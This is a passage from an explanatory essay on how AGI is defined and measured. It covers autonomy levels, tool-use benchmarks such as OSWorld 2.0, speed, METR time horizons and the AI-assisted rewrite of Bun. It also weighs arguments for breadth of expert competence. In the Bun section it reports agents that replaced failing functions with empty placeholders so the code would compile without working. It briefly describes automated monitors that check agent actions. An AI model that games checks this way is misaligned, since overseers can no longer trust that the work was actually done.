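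I find the comparison convincing about final goals, but less helpful for work in which each step depends on the result of the last. An oracle can't get a travel claim paid with a single answer, because the employer's website may reject the form for an unforeseen reason. But the woman could hire a clerk who repeatedly asks the oracle what to do next, does it and reports what happened. If the claim is paid, the oracle did the thinking. An agent works in much the same way, with the model as the oracle and the harness as the clerk.

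A question-answering system that lacks initiative can still do long projects, as long as it can say what to do next several hundred times in a row without losing track. Whether it can do this is a question about competence. The analogy to a perfect oracle doesn't help answer it, because a perfect oracle would never lose track.

### Autonomy on its own scale

Morris and colleagues also keep autonomy out of their capability grid, which covers performance and generality. They put it on a separate scale that describes how a person and an AI system divide the work. The last column of the table gives the capability at which they thought each arrangement was likely to work.

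| Autonomy level | Who does what | Example | Capability likely to be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | the person does everything | sketching with a pencil | none |
| 1, Tool | the person controls the task and automates small parts of it | checking grammar | competent narrow AI |
| 2, Consultant | the AI does substantial work, but only when asked | summarising a set of documents | expert narrow AI or emerging AGI |
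| 3, Collaborator | both set goals and share tasks as equals | training with a chess program | expert narrow AI or competent AGI |
| 4, Expert | the AI leads, and the person guides it or does parts of the task | advancing scientific discovery | expert AGI |
| 5, Agent | the AI is fully autonomous | a personal assistant that works alone | virtuoso AGI or superintelligence |

Greater capability makes higher levels of autonomy possible but doesn't require them. The oracle, for example, would stay at level 2 however much it knew. Morris and colleagues point out that people might build an AGI and choose not to let it act autonomously. People may prefer less automation for safety, for teaching or because they enjoy doing the work themselves.

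The last column has proved less accurate. Morris and colleagues expected full autonomy to need a system at about the 99th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, and the 2024 version of their paper listed autonomous personal assistants as not yet possible. By mid-2026, companies were selling agents that browse the web, manage files and operate desktop programs for their users, although even the best agents failed at most long computer tasks. These products may not count as level 5, which implies that a system acts as people intend without constant supervision and consults them when it should. Still, people have given machines a good deal of independence before the machines reached the expected level of competence, so a system's autonomy is poor evidence of its capability.

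### Whether a tool's competence belongs to the system

A model with a calculator can multiply long numbers perfectly. In a word problem it still has to work out which numbers to multiply, so most of the credit for a right answer belongs to the model. But if a model sends every chess position to a chess program and plays the recommended move, it will beat the world champion. A child could win the same way, so almost all the competence is in the chess program.

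One way to divide credit between a system and its tool is to give the same tool to other users. If they all succeed, success is little evidence of any one user's ability. By this standard, using a search engine to find two papers and noticing that they contradict each other takes skill, but copying an answer that someone has posted online doesn't. An external memory may contain notes that the system wrote itself. A system that writes useful notes and consults them at the right time deserves credit for both, even if it would fail without them.

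The right comparison also depends on the purpose of the test. Morris and colleagues give the example of deciding whether a self-driving car is safe enough. The realistic alternative is a driver with modern safety aids, so comparing the car with a driver who lacks them would not be very informative. An employer choosing between a person and a machine for a job should likewise let both use their usual tools. Someone who wants to know what the model itself has learned should remove the tools, as Hendrycks and colleagues do when they test recall of facts. A model's results with and without tools can therefore differ greatly without contradicting each other.

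### Tests of tool use, from GAIA to OSWorld 2.0

GAIA, a benchmark published by Mialon and colleagues in 2023, was an early attempt to test tool use on practical questions. Its 466 questions are conceptually simple for people but may require searching the web, reading a file and combining the results. Each has one short answer, so marking is easy. People got 92 per cent right, while GPT-4 with plug-in tools got 15 per cent. The researchers had to select the plug-ins for GPT-4, so its score reflects how well it used tools more than how well it chose them. The scores are now mainly of historical interest. A test of this kind can't show whether a system would notice if the situation changed while it was working, or whether it would leave someone's files disorganized.

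*OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) introduced a much harder test in June 2026. An agent must complete 108 everyday and professional tasks on a computer desktop. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes in the original OSWorld.

One task is a travel claim like the one above. The agent has to read the employer's guidelines, find receipts in an email account, match them to charges on a bank's website and recover missing personal details from an old claim. A new email can arrive halfway through and change what the agent should do. If the evidence is inconsistent, the agent is supposed to ask the user, who is simulated by another language model. The bank and email websites are private copies, so testers can reset them and check their final state.

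The benchmark has two scoring rules. Binary scoring counts a task only if the agent completes all of it. Partial scoring gives credit for checkpoints, and a task has about 27 of them on average. The best configuration at release, Claude Opus 4.8 with maximum reasoning, completed 20.6 per cent of the tasks and had a partial score of 54.8 per cent. If each completed task counts as 100 per cent, the unfinished ones averaged about 43 per cent, so the agent usually made some progress on the tasks it failed to complete.

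The same model had scored 83.5 per cent on a version of the older, shorter test. *OSWorld 2.0* attributes most of the failures to losing track of the task rather than to trouble with clicking or coding. Agents forgot constraints, missed messages that arrived during the work, guessed instead of asking and skipped the final check. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed between 20 and 24 per cent of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model in that comparison completed a task that takes a person more than 163 minutes. Giving the agents more initiative would not fix these failures of competence.

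OpenAI later reported 72.6 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, according to AGI Society, which quotes the figure without the scoring rule. If the score includes partial credit, it should be compared with the earlier partial-credit score of 54.8 per cent, not with the full-completion rate of 20.6 per cent from about three months before. That would still be a large improvement, but an employer could not tell from it how often the agent finished the work. An agent could average 72.6 per cent by completing that share of the tasks and getting nothing on the rest, or by earning 72.6 per cent of the credit on every task without completing any.

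The available tools can also differ. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), for example, gave an agent text commands for inspecting files and running scripts, in addition to the mouse and keyboard actions that most of the official baselines used. A fair comparison would use the same scoring rule, tools and step limit for every agent.

Every task in the benchmark starts with a request, so the benchmark tests whether an agent can choose tools and intermediate goals but not whether it can decide what is worth doing. Only six of the 108 tasks are labeled as testing whether the agent asks the user for help at the right moment, so they provide little evidence about an ability that Morris and colleagues consider a prerequisite for AGI.

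### Why some criteria include speed

Hendrycks and colleagues split their speed component into ten one-point tests, and a system passes a test if it is at least as fast as the average well-educated adult. The tests include saying "hello" as soon as it has read an instruction, deciding which of two numbers is larger, and closing a row of browser tabs with a virtual mouse. Time spent on unnecessary "thinking" counts against the system. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both passed the tests of reading, writing and simple arithmetic and failed the other seven, GPT-5 mostly because it was slow with images and sound. Leaving out the speed component would have made little difference to either model's average, raising GPT-5's from 57 to 60 per cent and keeping GPT-4's at 27.

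Some tasks have their own speed requirements. A collision warning is useless after the crash. Conversation is hard when one person pauses for a minute before each reply, and Hendrycks and colleagues give a separate point for conversation without long delays. Even office software can require a quick response. In six *OSWorld 2.0* tasks, the screen keeps changing between when the agent looks at it and when it acts. In one, a pop-up moves around while the agent is trying to make a booking.

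The usual reason for leaving speed out is that it depends on hardware. If engineers move a program to a computer twice as fast, it gives the same answers in half the time, but it would be odd to call it more intelligent. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter left efficiency out of their definition of intelligence, though they did not consider it unimportant. Fast output is also not necessary for general intelligence, since a person who has it may type with her eyes at only a few words a minute. Nor is it sufficient, since a pocket calculator answers almost instantly.

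Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, object that ignoring time completely makes intelligence look easier to build than it is, because a program could solve many problems by trying every possible answer. Such a program might eventually find the right chess move, but the number of positions grows so quickly that no real computer could finish the search. This argument is about how many steps a method needs, rather than how many seconds it takes, so a criterion could reasonably exclude methods that need an impossible amount of computation without requiring a system to respond as quickly as a person.

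Suppose an electricity company asks two systems why part of its network keeps failing. One replies in two seconds with the most common cause, which is wrong in this case, and the other finds the real fault after six hours. Neither answer is much help if the power is due to fail again in ten minutes, but if the company has a week, only the slow system is useful. Faster computers might cut its six hours to six minutes, whereas the fast system may give the same shallow answer however long it has. The best way to tell the two apart is to give each more time and compare the results.

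### A test for agents of any speed

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe designed a test to work for people, animals and machines, whether they react in microseconds or hours, and to produce a rough score whenever the examiner stops it. They therefore called it an anytime test.

The agent plays a series of small games, or environments. In each one it makes an observation, chooses an action and receives a reward between −1 and 1. In one example, a robot sees a white ball and a black ball in two of three cells and presses one of three buttons. The button for the white ball's cell earns 1, the black ball's −1 and the empty cell's 0. The first cell holds the white ball more often than the black one, so a robot that always presses the first button averages 0.5. One that always presses the second, or always the third, averages −0.25. Pressing at random averages 0, and a robot that works out the rule earns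 1 every time. The test uses only environments in which random play averages 0, so an agent can't get a good score just by acting often.

The examiner keeps track of two quantities: the complexity of the next environment, *ξ*, and the time allowed in it, *τ*. Complexity depends on the length of the shortest program that can produce the environment and on how long that program takes to respond. The test then proceeds as follows:

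1. Start with *ξ* at 1 and *τ* at one microsecond.
2. Choose an environment of about complexity *ξ* that the agent has not yet seen.
3. Let the agent act in it for time *τ*, and record its average reward, *r*.
4. Change the complexity to *ξ* + *ξr*/2. At a complexity of 4, an average reward of 0.5 raises it to 5, and one of −0.5 lowers it to 3.
5. Increase the time by half, and repeat from step 2.
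6. When the test stops, average the rewards from all the environments.

An agent could try to cheat by making one random move, getting lucky and then doing nothing. To prevent this, the examiner counts fewer of an agent's actions the earlier it stops, so an agent that stops after a single lucky move gets nothing for it. If an agent makes ten moves in the first fifth of the time and then rests, only the first two count.

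Hernández-Orallo and Dowe give the results they would expect from three kinds of agent. These are predictions rather than measurements.

| Agent | Stopped after microseconds | Stopped after several minutes | Never stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very fast, acting at random | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fairly slow but intelligent, such as a person | 0 | above 0 | above 0 |
| Very fast and superintelligent | above 0 | above 0 | above 0 |

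The test lets a slow agent show what it can do, but speed still affects the score. With the published settings, the time allowed reaches about one second after 34 rounds. A person who needs a second to act scores zero in all 34, and those zeros stay in the average. Because the rounds keep getting longer, playing another 34 would take about three weeks, and even a perfect reward in each would bring her score to only 0.5. A machine that played just as well but reacted in microseconds would score close to 1.

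The examiner can reduce this penalty by starting at one second instead of one microsecond, and Hernández-Orallo and Dowe allow such changes when something is known about the agent. But scores from tests with different starting times are not directly comparable. Publishing how well an agent does at each time limit may be more informative than combining everything into one number. The electricity company could then see that one system is better for the first minute and the other after that.

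### Latency, total time and cost

"Fast" can also refer to latency, the delay before a system responds, or to total time, how long it takes to finish the whole job. A system may respond at once and still take all day to complete a report. A hundred copies working on separate parts of the report may finish sooner without any one of them responding faster. Computing power is a third quantity, since the hundred copies may use more of it in total than a single slow one.

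The results in *OSWorld 2.0* show that time and cost do not always change together. Allowing Claude Opus 4.8 to send several actions at once reduced the average number of turns per task from 190.5 to 103, but the cost per task fell only from about $76 to $72. (A turn is one round of looking at the screen and acting, so the number of turns roughly indicates total time.) GPT-5.5 needed 95 turns and about $25 per task, but it completed only 13 per cent of the tasks. Dividing the cost per task by the share of tasks completed gives roughly $350 per completed task for Claude Opus 4.8 and $200 for GPT-5.5.

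A criterion for replacing workers has to account for cost, but one for general intelligence doesn't have to. Hendrycks and colleagues use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for a system that does almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people. A machine that could do everything a well-educated adult can do, but cost $10,000 an hour, could meet their definition of AGI and still replace almost no workers.

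## Whether creating software on its own initiative is enough

Tool use and speed are at most parts of general intelligence, but one ability on some lists might bring the rest with it. A good programmer can write a chess program, a translator and a tax calculator. This suggests an argument that a system able to create software on its own initiative needs no other qualification for AGI:

1. People can do most intellectual work through a computer.
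2. A system that can write any program can build the tools it lacks for that work.
3. A system that can improve AI software can add the abilities that no tool supplies.
4. A system that creates software on its own initiative is therefore general, or can make itself so.

Each step relies on an assumption. The claim about computers assumes that the work happens on the screen. A ward manager fills in the rota on a computer, but she walks around the ward to find out who is exhausted. The claim about tools assumes that the system can notice what it lacks, describe it precisely enough to program, and tell whether the program works. The claim about AI software assumes that better AI comes mainly from better code, rather than from computing power, data and good judgement about what to try.

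The conclusion also depends on counting abilities a system could acquire as abilities it already has. Someone who could learn Portuguese in a year doesn't speak it today. A commenter on *AGI is Here* drew a similar distinction by calling AGI "latent" rather than here.

### How long a task AI agents can complete

The best-known measure of progress at software work is the time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a system completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives estimates based on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR produces an estimate as follows:

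1. Pay professionals with about five years' experience to do each task, and take the geometric mean of the successful times. (For some tasks METR has to rely on experts' estimates instead.)
2. Run the AI agent six times on each task, score the runs automatically, and have people review any that look like cheating.
3. Fit a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time the task takes a person.
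4. Find the task length at which the predicted chance is 50 per cent.

The curve is a logistic regression on the logarithm of the human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. (Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks AI progress.) It can be written as

P(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50 per cent horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 16 hours and *b* is 1, the agent should complete 80 per cent of four-hour tasks and 20 per cent of 64-hour tasks.

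An agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds on about half of two-hour tasks overall, but its chance of success varies from task to task. GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always completed about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest.

On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart. The model's horizon was at least 16 hours, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, compared with about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024. METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To find the point at which a model's success rate falls to half, testers need many tasks that it fails about half the time. When a model can complete nearly all the tasks, a few hard or faulty ones can change the estimate a lot. Sixteen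 hours is therefore best read as a lower bound, and a later model with a reported horizon of 30 hours might not be any better.

The figure doesn't mean that the model can do 16 hours of any intellectual work. The professionals come to each task with little background, like new employees, so a task that takes them 16 hours may take someone who knows the project much less time. METR found similar growth in other fields but very different horizons, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. A horizon two orders of magnitude shorter than 16 hours is about ten minutes. Agents also do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when scoring is automatic. All this counts against inferring general competence from programming, even for other work done on a computer.

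### Rewriting half a million lines of code

Agents can build large programs. In May 2026 Jarred Sumner used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate Bun, a popular program for running JavaScript, from Zig into Rust. Zig programmers manage memory by hand, and Rust's compiler rejects many of the mistakes that result. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, and the translation took 11 days with one engineer supervising.

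According to Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), he spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig patterns in Rust, and tried the method on three of the 1,448 files. He then set up loops in which one copy of Claude translated a file, two others looked for faults and another made corrections. Up to 64 copies worked at once. They finished the first draft in about two days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, but none of it ran. Claude spent the rest of the time fixing about 16,000 compiler errors and then the failing tests.

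The computing would have cost about $165,000 at public prices. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he has an interest in the result. But people outside the company can check some of it. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files inside the released version of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and concluded that the new Bun was running on millions of devices.

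This is strong evidence that a system can write a very large program when it has a complete description of what the program should do, which the old version of Bun provided. Bun's test suite made more than a million checks and did not depend on the language Bun was written in, so it worked on the new version without changes. Even so, the translation introduced 19 known faults, which Sumner's team later fixed. In one, a necessary instruction was inside a debugging check that Rust removed from the released program, so a feature that worked for the developers broke for users.

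Sumner also had to notice when the agents met a target without doing what he wanted. When he told them to get all the components to compile, they replaced functions that had errors with empty placeholders, so the code would have compiled without doing its job. He changed the instructions, and within a few hours the agents stopped doing this.

Most of the tools a system might lack can't be tested against a large set of known answers. Suppose a system is bad at judging short stories and decides to write a program that grades them. It needs the judgement it lacks to tell whether the grades are right. It could instead train the program on thousands of readers' ratings, which might work well for stories. But nobody has thousands of reliable ratings of whether a company should enter a new market or whether a peace treaty will last, and the outcomes may not be known for years. The claim that a programmer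 can build any missing tool is most plausible for abilities that somebody else can already measure.

### Research with a score and without one

Improving AI software is sometimes as easy to check as translating Bun. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible without changing the results. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Anthropic cautions that the speedup depends on how much the original code can be improved, so the result doesn't imply that real training would become 52 times faster.

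Anthropic also gave agents the more open problem of whether a weak AI model can supervise the training of a stronger one. Each method was scored on how much it closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. If those were 60 and 80 per cent, a method that reached 75 would close three quarters of the gap. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. The agents proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and the scoring rule, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

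In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on tasks without a score, using the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was how to describe and control the personas a language model adopts. The other was how to detect when a model that works with tables is given data unlike the data it usually handles. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use and a separate budget for experiments. It then had to submit a paper, which researchers who had written the original paper reviewed.

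The agents handled the engineering themselves, repairing computing environments and running hundreds of experiments, and needed help with only one software fault. Nine of the eleven team collaborators who answered had expected them to get stuck in errors they could not resolve. But the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They thought the opening hypotheses were sensible and similar to their own early ideas, but the agents had then abandoned the ambitious ones after small, weak experiments. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

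The agents could send drafts to AI reviewers, which found many of the same faults as the human experts, so lack of feedback was not the whole problem. The agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims instead of starting again with a better idea. They seem to have lacked the judgement to recognise which criticisms were fatal, and better programming would not give them that judgement.

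Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of the core team were known for doubting that AI would soon improve itself out of control. They repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and its maker's harness, and this agent failed in much the same ways, although it spent its $3,000 in just over two days. They plan to test newer models, including Claude Opus 5, which might do better.

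The agents succeeded with Anthropic's problem and failed with these two, which fits the view that they depend on having a score they can try to improve, but doesn't prove it, because the problems and models also differed. Anthropic's study of its researchers' decisions suggests that the models' judgement is improving but still worse than a good researcher's. At 129 points where a researcher had taken a wrong turn, an AI judge preferred Mythos Preview's suggested next step 64 per cent of the time, up from 51 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5. At 127 points where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time.

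### How much of Anthropic's work Claude does

Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it counts lines rather than their value. In a March survey of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without AI. Such estimates are hard to trust, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"*, which examines an earlier Anthropic risk report, cites METR research on how difficult it is to get well-calibrated answers to similar surveys.

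By August, Anthropic believed that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Eight times as much code is compatible with less than twice as much research because code is only part of the work. Amdahl's law gives the overall speed-up as

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

where *f* is the share of the original time that a faster method affects and *s* is how much faster that part becomes. If coding took half the time and is now eight times faster, the whole job is only about 1.8 times faster. Anthropic has already found that people can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

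In September, Anthropic published a measure that covers research work as well as code. Its scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI identifies a problem, then develops, tests and deploys a solution without human involvement. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that Claude "leads" work at AL4, where it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. None of the measured work was at AL5.

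This figure is the most direct evidence that agents are taking over larger parts of AI development, but Anthropic measured it itself, using Slack messages and other internal records. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company plans to give outside evaluators access similar to its employees', which may let them check the figure.

### Who was in charge

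Even if general intelligence doesn't require a system to choose its final goals, the argument from software depends on the system finding and filling the gaps in its own abilities. If a person has to tell it what it lacks, the person supplies part of the generality. The table shows how much of the finding and filling people did in each case.

| Result | Who set the goal | Who checked the work | Who could stop it |
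|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizons | METR's staff | automatic scoring, plus human review of suspicious runs | METR's staff, who also limited time and output |
| Translation of Bun | Sumner | the test suite, copies of Claude and Sumner | Sumner, who watched the loops and merged the result |
| Code merged at Anthropic | usually an engineer | an automated Claude reviewer and engineers | the engineers |
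| Research on weak supervisors | Anthropic's researchers | a scoring rule written by people | Anthropic's researchers |
| Work that Claude "leads" | a person, in a high-level prompt | a human supervisor | the supervisor, or an automated monitor |
| Research by Kirgis and colleagues' agents | authors of the original papers | AI reviewers, then the original authors | Kirgis and colleagues, who also set the budget and deadline |

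In every case people chose the goal, although the agents often chose the method. Anthropic describes the same division as a career path, in which a junior employee fixes a broken export button, a more experienced one investigates why a network slows down, and a senior one decides what the team should build next quarter. Claude can now do much of the first two kinds of work, but Anthropic says large gaps remain in choosing goals.

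People have handed more of the checking to automated systems than the table may suggest. About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at a time in August. Mint reports that an automated monitor examined every action before it took place and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in the month. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week for further automated review, and about 50 of them reached a person.

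### Whether AI already improves itself

Some people think this already amounts to "seed AI", an older term for a system that improves itself into something much more capable. They point out that developers have models criticise their own answers and then train them on the critiques, so a model's judgement shapes its next version. Others reply that people still curate the training material, do much of the engineering and make sure the results are better, and that seed AI has to do without this help.

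The two sides mostly agree about what the models do and disagree about how much human help a system can have and still qualify for the term. A whole company, including its staff, models and computers, can be called self-improving without its models being generally intelligent. Engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades, and nobody concluded that those computers were generally intelligent. A better test is whether the improvement would continue if people stopped directing it. Anthropic says "We are not there yet" about AI that designs its own successor, although it has more reason than most to announce success.

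The share of the work done by humans could still shrink quickly. Anthropic argues that most AI progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, that Claude does this well, and that judgement may be another skill that models lack for a time and then acquire. A system might also write its own training exercises for abilities it lacks. This is the strongest version of the argument from software, because the system would only need a way to learn those abilities. But it would have to be able to check the answers to its exercises, so it would still have the most trouble with work that is hard to check. Some forecasts therefore give separate dates for an automated coder and AGI.

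Even a system that improves without human help may not become general. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, started with random moves and learned to beat the best chess programs by playing against itself. It learned from the result of each game, which the rules determined, and became superhuman at chess without learning to do anything outside board games. An AI that rewrites its own software could likewise keep getting better at whatever its tests measure, and people would still have to try it on law, medicine or teaching to find out whether it had improved at those.

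## The case for breadth of expert competence

Supporters of broad expert competence would start by testing a machine in a range of expert fields. People judge a neighbour to be generally intelligent after seeing her do her job, argue about politics, help a child with fractions and follow a recipe, without testing her working memory or reaction time. On this view, a machine that does as many different things equally well should also be called generally intelligent, whatever faculties it relies on.

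A person blind from birth also easily qualifies under this approach, which is based on how many things a person does well, even though a rule requiring every ability on a list that includes vision would exclude her.

### Sufficient breadth and depth

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) defend this view in a *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* They start with a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, and refine it to sufficient breadth and depth of ability. Breadth means ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and depth means strong rather than superficial performance in them.

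They give no number for "sufficient" because they think any exact threshold would be arbitrary, and rely on clear cases instead. Humans have general intelligence and a pocket calculator doesn't, although it is superhuman at arithmetic. Many useful concepts lack an exact threshold. For example, the Amazon is a forest and a garden with two apple trees isn't, even though nobody can say how many trees make a forest.

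Erika Johnson, who wrote about the essay for the University of California, lists four things that Chen and colleagues say general intelligence does not require:

- Perfection. Few people know everything even about their own specialism.
- Universality. No person can do every cognitive task, and an octopus can control eight arms independently, which no human can do.
- Similarity to humans. The human brain is only one kind of cognitive architecture.
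- Superintelligence. People are generally intelligent without exceeding human ability.

Each point answers a common objection to calling a model AGI, such as that it makes mistakes or has no body. Chen and colleagues answer the objection about the body with the example of the physicist Stephen Hawking, who interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech but was no less intelligent as a result.

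They then sort the evidence into three tiers, each more demanding than the last.

| Tier | What counts as evidence | Whether current models reach it, according to Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test | basic literacy and adequate conversation | yes |
| Expert | gold-medal results in olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, competent creative and practical reasoning | yes |
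| Superhuman | revolutionary scientific discoveries | not claimed, and few people reach it either |

For the lowest tier, Johnson cites a 2025 experiment in which judges comparing GPT-4.5 with a real person took the model for the human 73 per cent of the time. No single result settles the matter, but Chen and colleagues think the evidence accumulates, as it does when we get to know a person. We credit most people with general intelligence on evidence from the lowest tier, so demanding a scientific revolution from a machine is a double standard. Chen concludes that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too".

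This is a strong reply to anyone who treats a single mistake as disqualifying. The expert tier is weaker than it looks, though. Anyone can check an olympiad medal, but a medal in mathematics is evidence of depth in one field. The evidence of breadth is mostly "competent creative and practical reasoning", and whether a system shows that is a matter of judgement.

Daniel Story, commenting on the post *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, finds Chen and colleagues' definition of general intelligence inconsistent. They first define it by what humans can do. But they accuse critics who mention physical tasks of anthropocentric bias, and point out that people would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio. Story agrees that the alien might be intelligent but says it would lack some of the abilities in the original definition, such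 as motor control. Chen and colleagues could answer that "sufficient breadth" replaces the original definition, but they would then need some other way to decide which human tasks a system may skip.

The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that the essay slips from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), although many people use "AGI" for something much more demanding. Somebody could accept that today's models have general intelligence in the sense that a ten-year-old does, and still deny that they are AGI as OpenAI's charter defines it.

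### From behaviour to intelligence

Chen and colleagues point out that we infer other people's understanding from how they behave, talk and solve problems, without looking inside their heads. Philosophers call this inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that best accounts for the evidence. If a colleague translates a contract, finds the mistake in a budget and calms down an angry client, her intelligence explains all three better than luck or three memorised scripts. Chen and colleagues want people to reason about machines in the same way.

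The philosopher Tim Maudlin replies at Daily Nous that a good inference uses all the evidence, including what we know about how the behaviour came about. His example is a look-up table that stores a suitable reply to every possible message. It could hold a conversation as well as any person, but the only intelligence involved would be that of the people who filled it in. He also compares the inference to judging fruit in a grocery shop, where a glance is enough to tell that an apple grew on a tree unless you know that many people have been making convincing fakes.

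Nobody could build the table, because 26 letters and a space allow about 10^143 possible messages of 100 characters, and the visible universe has only about 10^80 atoms. Maudlin accepts this but says the example still proves that the right behaviour doesn't guarantee intelligence. He is correct, but Chen and colleagues only need intelligence to be the best explanation of the behaviour, and a table that can't be built doesn't explain what a real machine does. Maudlin adds that language models show that an unintelligent system of manageable size can give mostly good answers. This assumes that the models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

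A more realistic alternative explanation is that a model saw many similar questions during training. This becomes less plausible as the tasks become more varied and unfamiliar, so the argument depends heavily on breadth. The inference would also be stronger if researchers could explain how the models do what they do. Bergen, one of Chen's co-authors, tells Johnson that they lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged.

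### The claim that AGI arrived in 2023

More than two years earlier, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig made a similar argument about much weaker models in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. They said the models were general in five respects: the topics they covered, the tasks they attempted, the kinds of input and output they handled, the languages they used, and their ability to follow new instructions.

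The last of these matters most to their argument. A user can describe a task that no engineer planned for, give a few examples or none, and get a reasonable attempt, whereas a narrow system can only do what its designers had in mind. In one prompt, they ask for "equiantonyms", a made-up word for opposites with the same number of letters, such as *give* and *take*.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig compare these models to ENIAC, a computer completed in 1945. It was slow and unreliable by later standards, but people now recognise it as the first general-purpose electronic computer because its users could program it for many kinds of calculation. Later computers improved on its speed, memory and reliability without being any more general.

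Comparing general intelligence to general-purpose computing is less helpful than it seems, because generality has an exact meaning for computers. Given enough time and memory, a universal computer can run any program that another computer can, so a slow one still gets the right answer eventually. A weak language model that gets a tax question wrong won't necessarily get it right if it runs for longer. Its generality is harder to separate from its performance, which supports Morris and colleagues' view that AGI needs both. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran makes the related point at Daily Nous that Alan Turing had a clear idea of universal computation, but it isn't obvious that he would have applied the same idea to intelligence.

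Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also limit their claim to information tasks. They say the models could do almost any such task that people can do, if it can be stated and answered in ordinary language and the result can be measured. These limits exclude much of what a manager or a nurse does. The two writers also admit that the models could pass law and medical exams without being fully qualified lawyers or doctors. Examiners assume that a person who passes such an exam can handle many related questions. That assumption is less safe for a model, because training can fit the model narrowly to the kinds of question in the exam.

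Agüera y Arcas and Norvig recommend a scorecard with many dimensions instead of a single yes or no, and argue that apparent leaps in ability can come from the scoring. Suppose a model solves addition problems with five-digit answers and gets each digit right independently with the same probability. As this probability rises from 50 to 80 to 95 per cent, the share of completely correct answers rises from 3 to 33 to 77 per cent. A test with no partial credit makes this steady progress look sudden. If general intelligence is continuous, it is odd to announce that generality "has already been achieved", but they reply that there is still a meaningful break between systems that do a fixed set of tasks and systems that take on new ones.

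*Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (Marcus, 2023) placed the essay in a long line of premature claims about AGI. Agüera y Arcas has not changed his mind. He tells Musser that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that mastering it gives a system a much broader capacity. Predicting the next word takes knowledge of the world as well as grammar. Language doesn't play this role in people, since some patients with brain damage lose it and can still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. Agüera y Arcas answers that language models don't separate language from reasoning so cleanly.

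### Stricter versions

Many people who define AGI by breadth of expert competence would not count a 2023 chatbot as AGI. The table compares how much performance and breadth the main versions of this criterion require, and what each version adds.

| Version | Performance | Breadth | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | competent | nearly any measurable information task that people can put into words | following new instructions |
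| Chen and colleagues | strong, but not perfect | several domains | none |
| Morris and colleagues, "Competent AGI" | median of skilled adults | most cognitive tasks | learning new tasks, knowing when to ask for help |
| METR | expert | the vast majority of non-physical work | projects that last months |
| OpenAI's charter | better than humans | most economically valuable work | high autonomy |
| Amodei's "powerful AI" | smarter than a Nobel Prize winner | most relevant fields | long independent work, digital tools, many copies, high speed |

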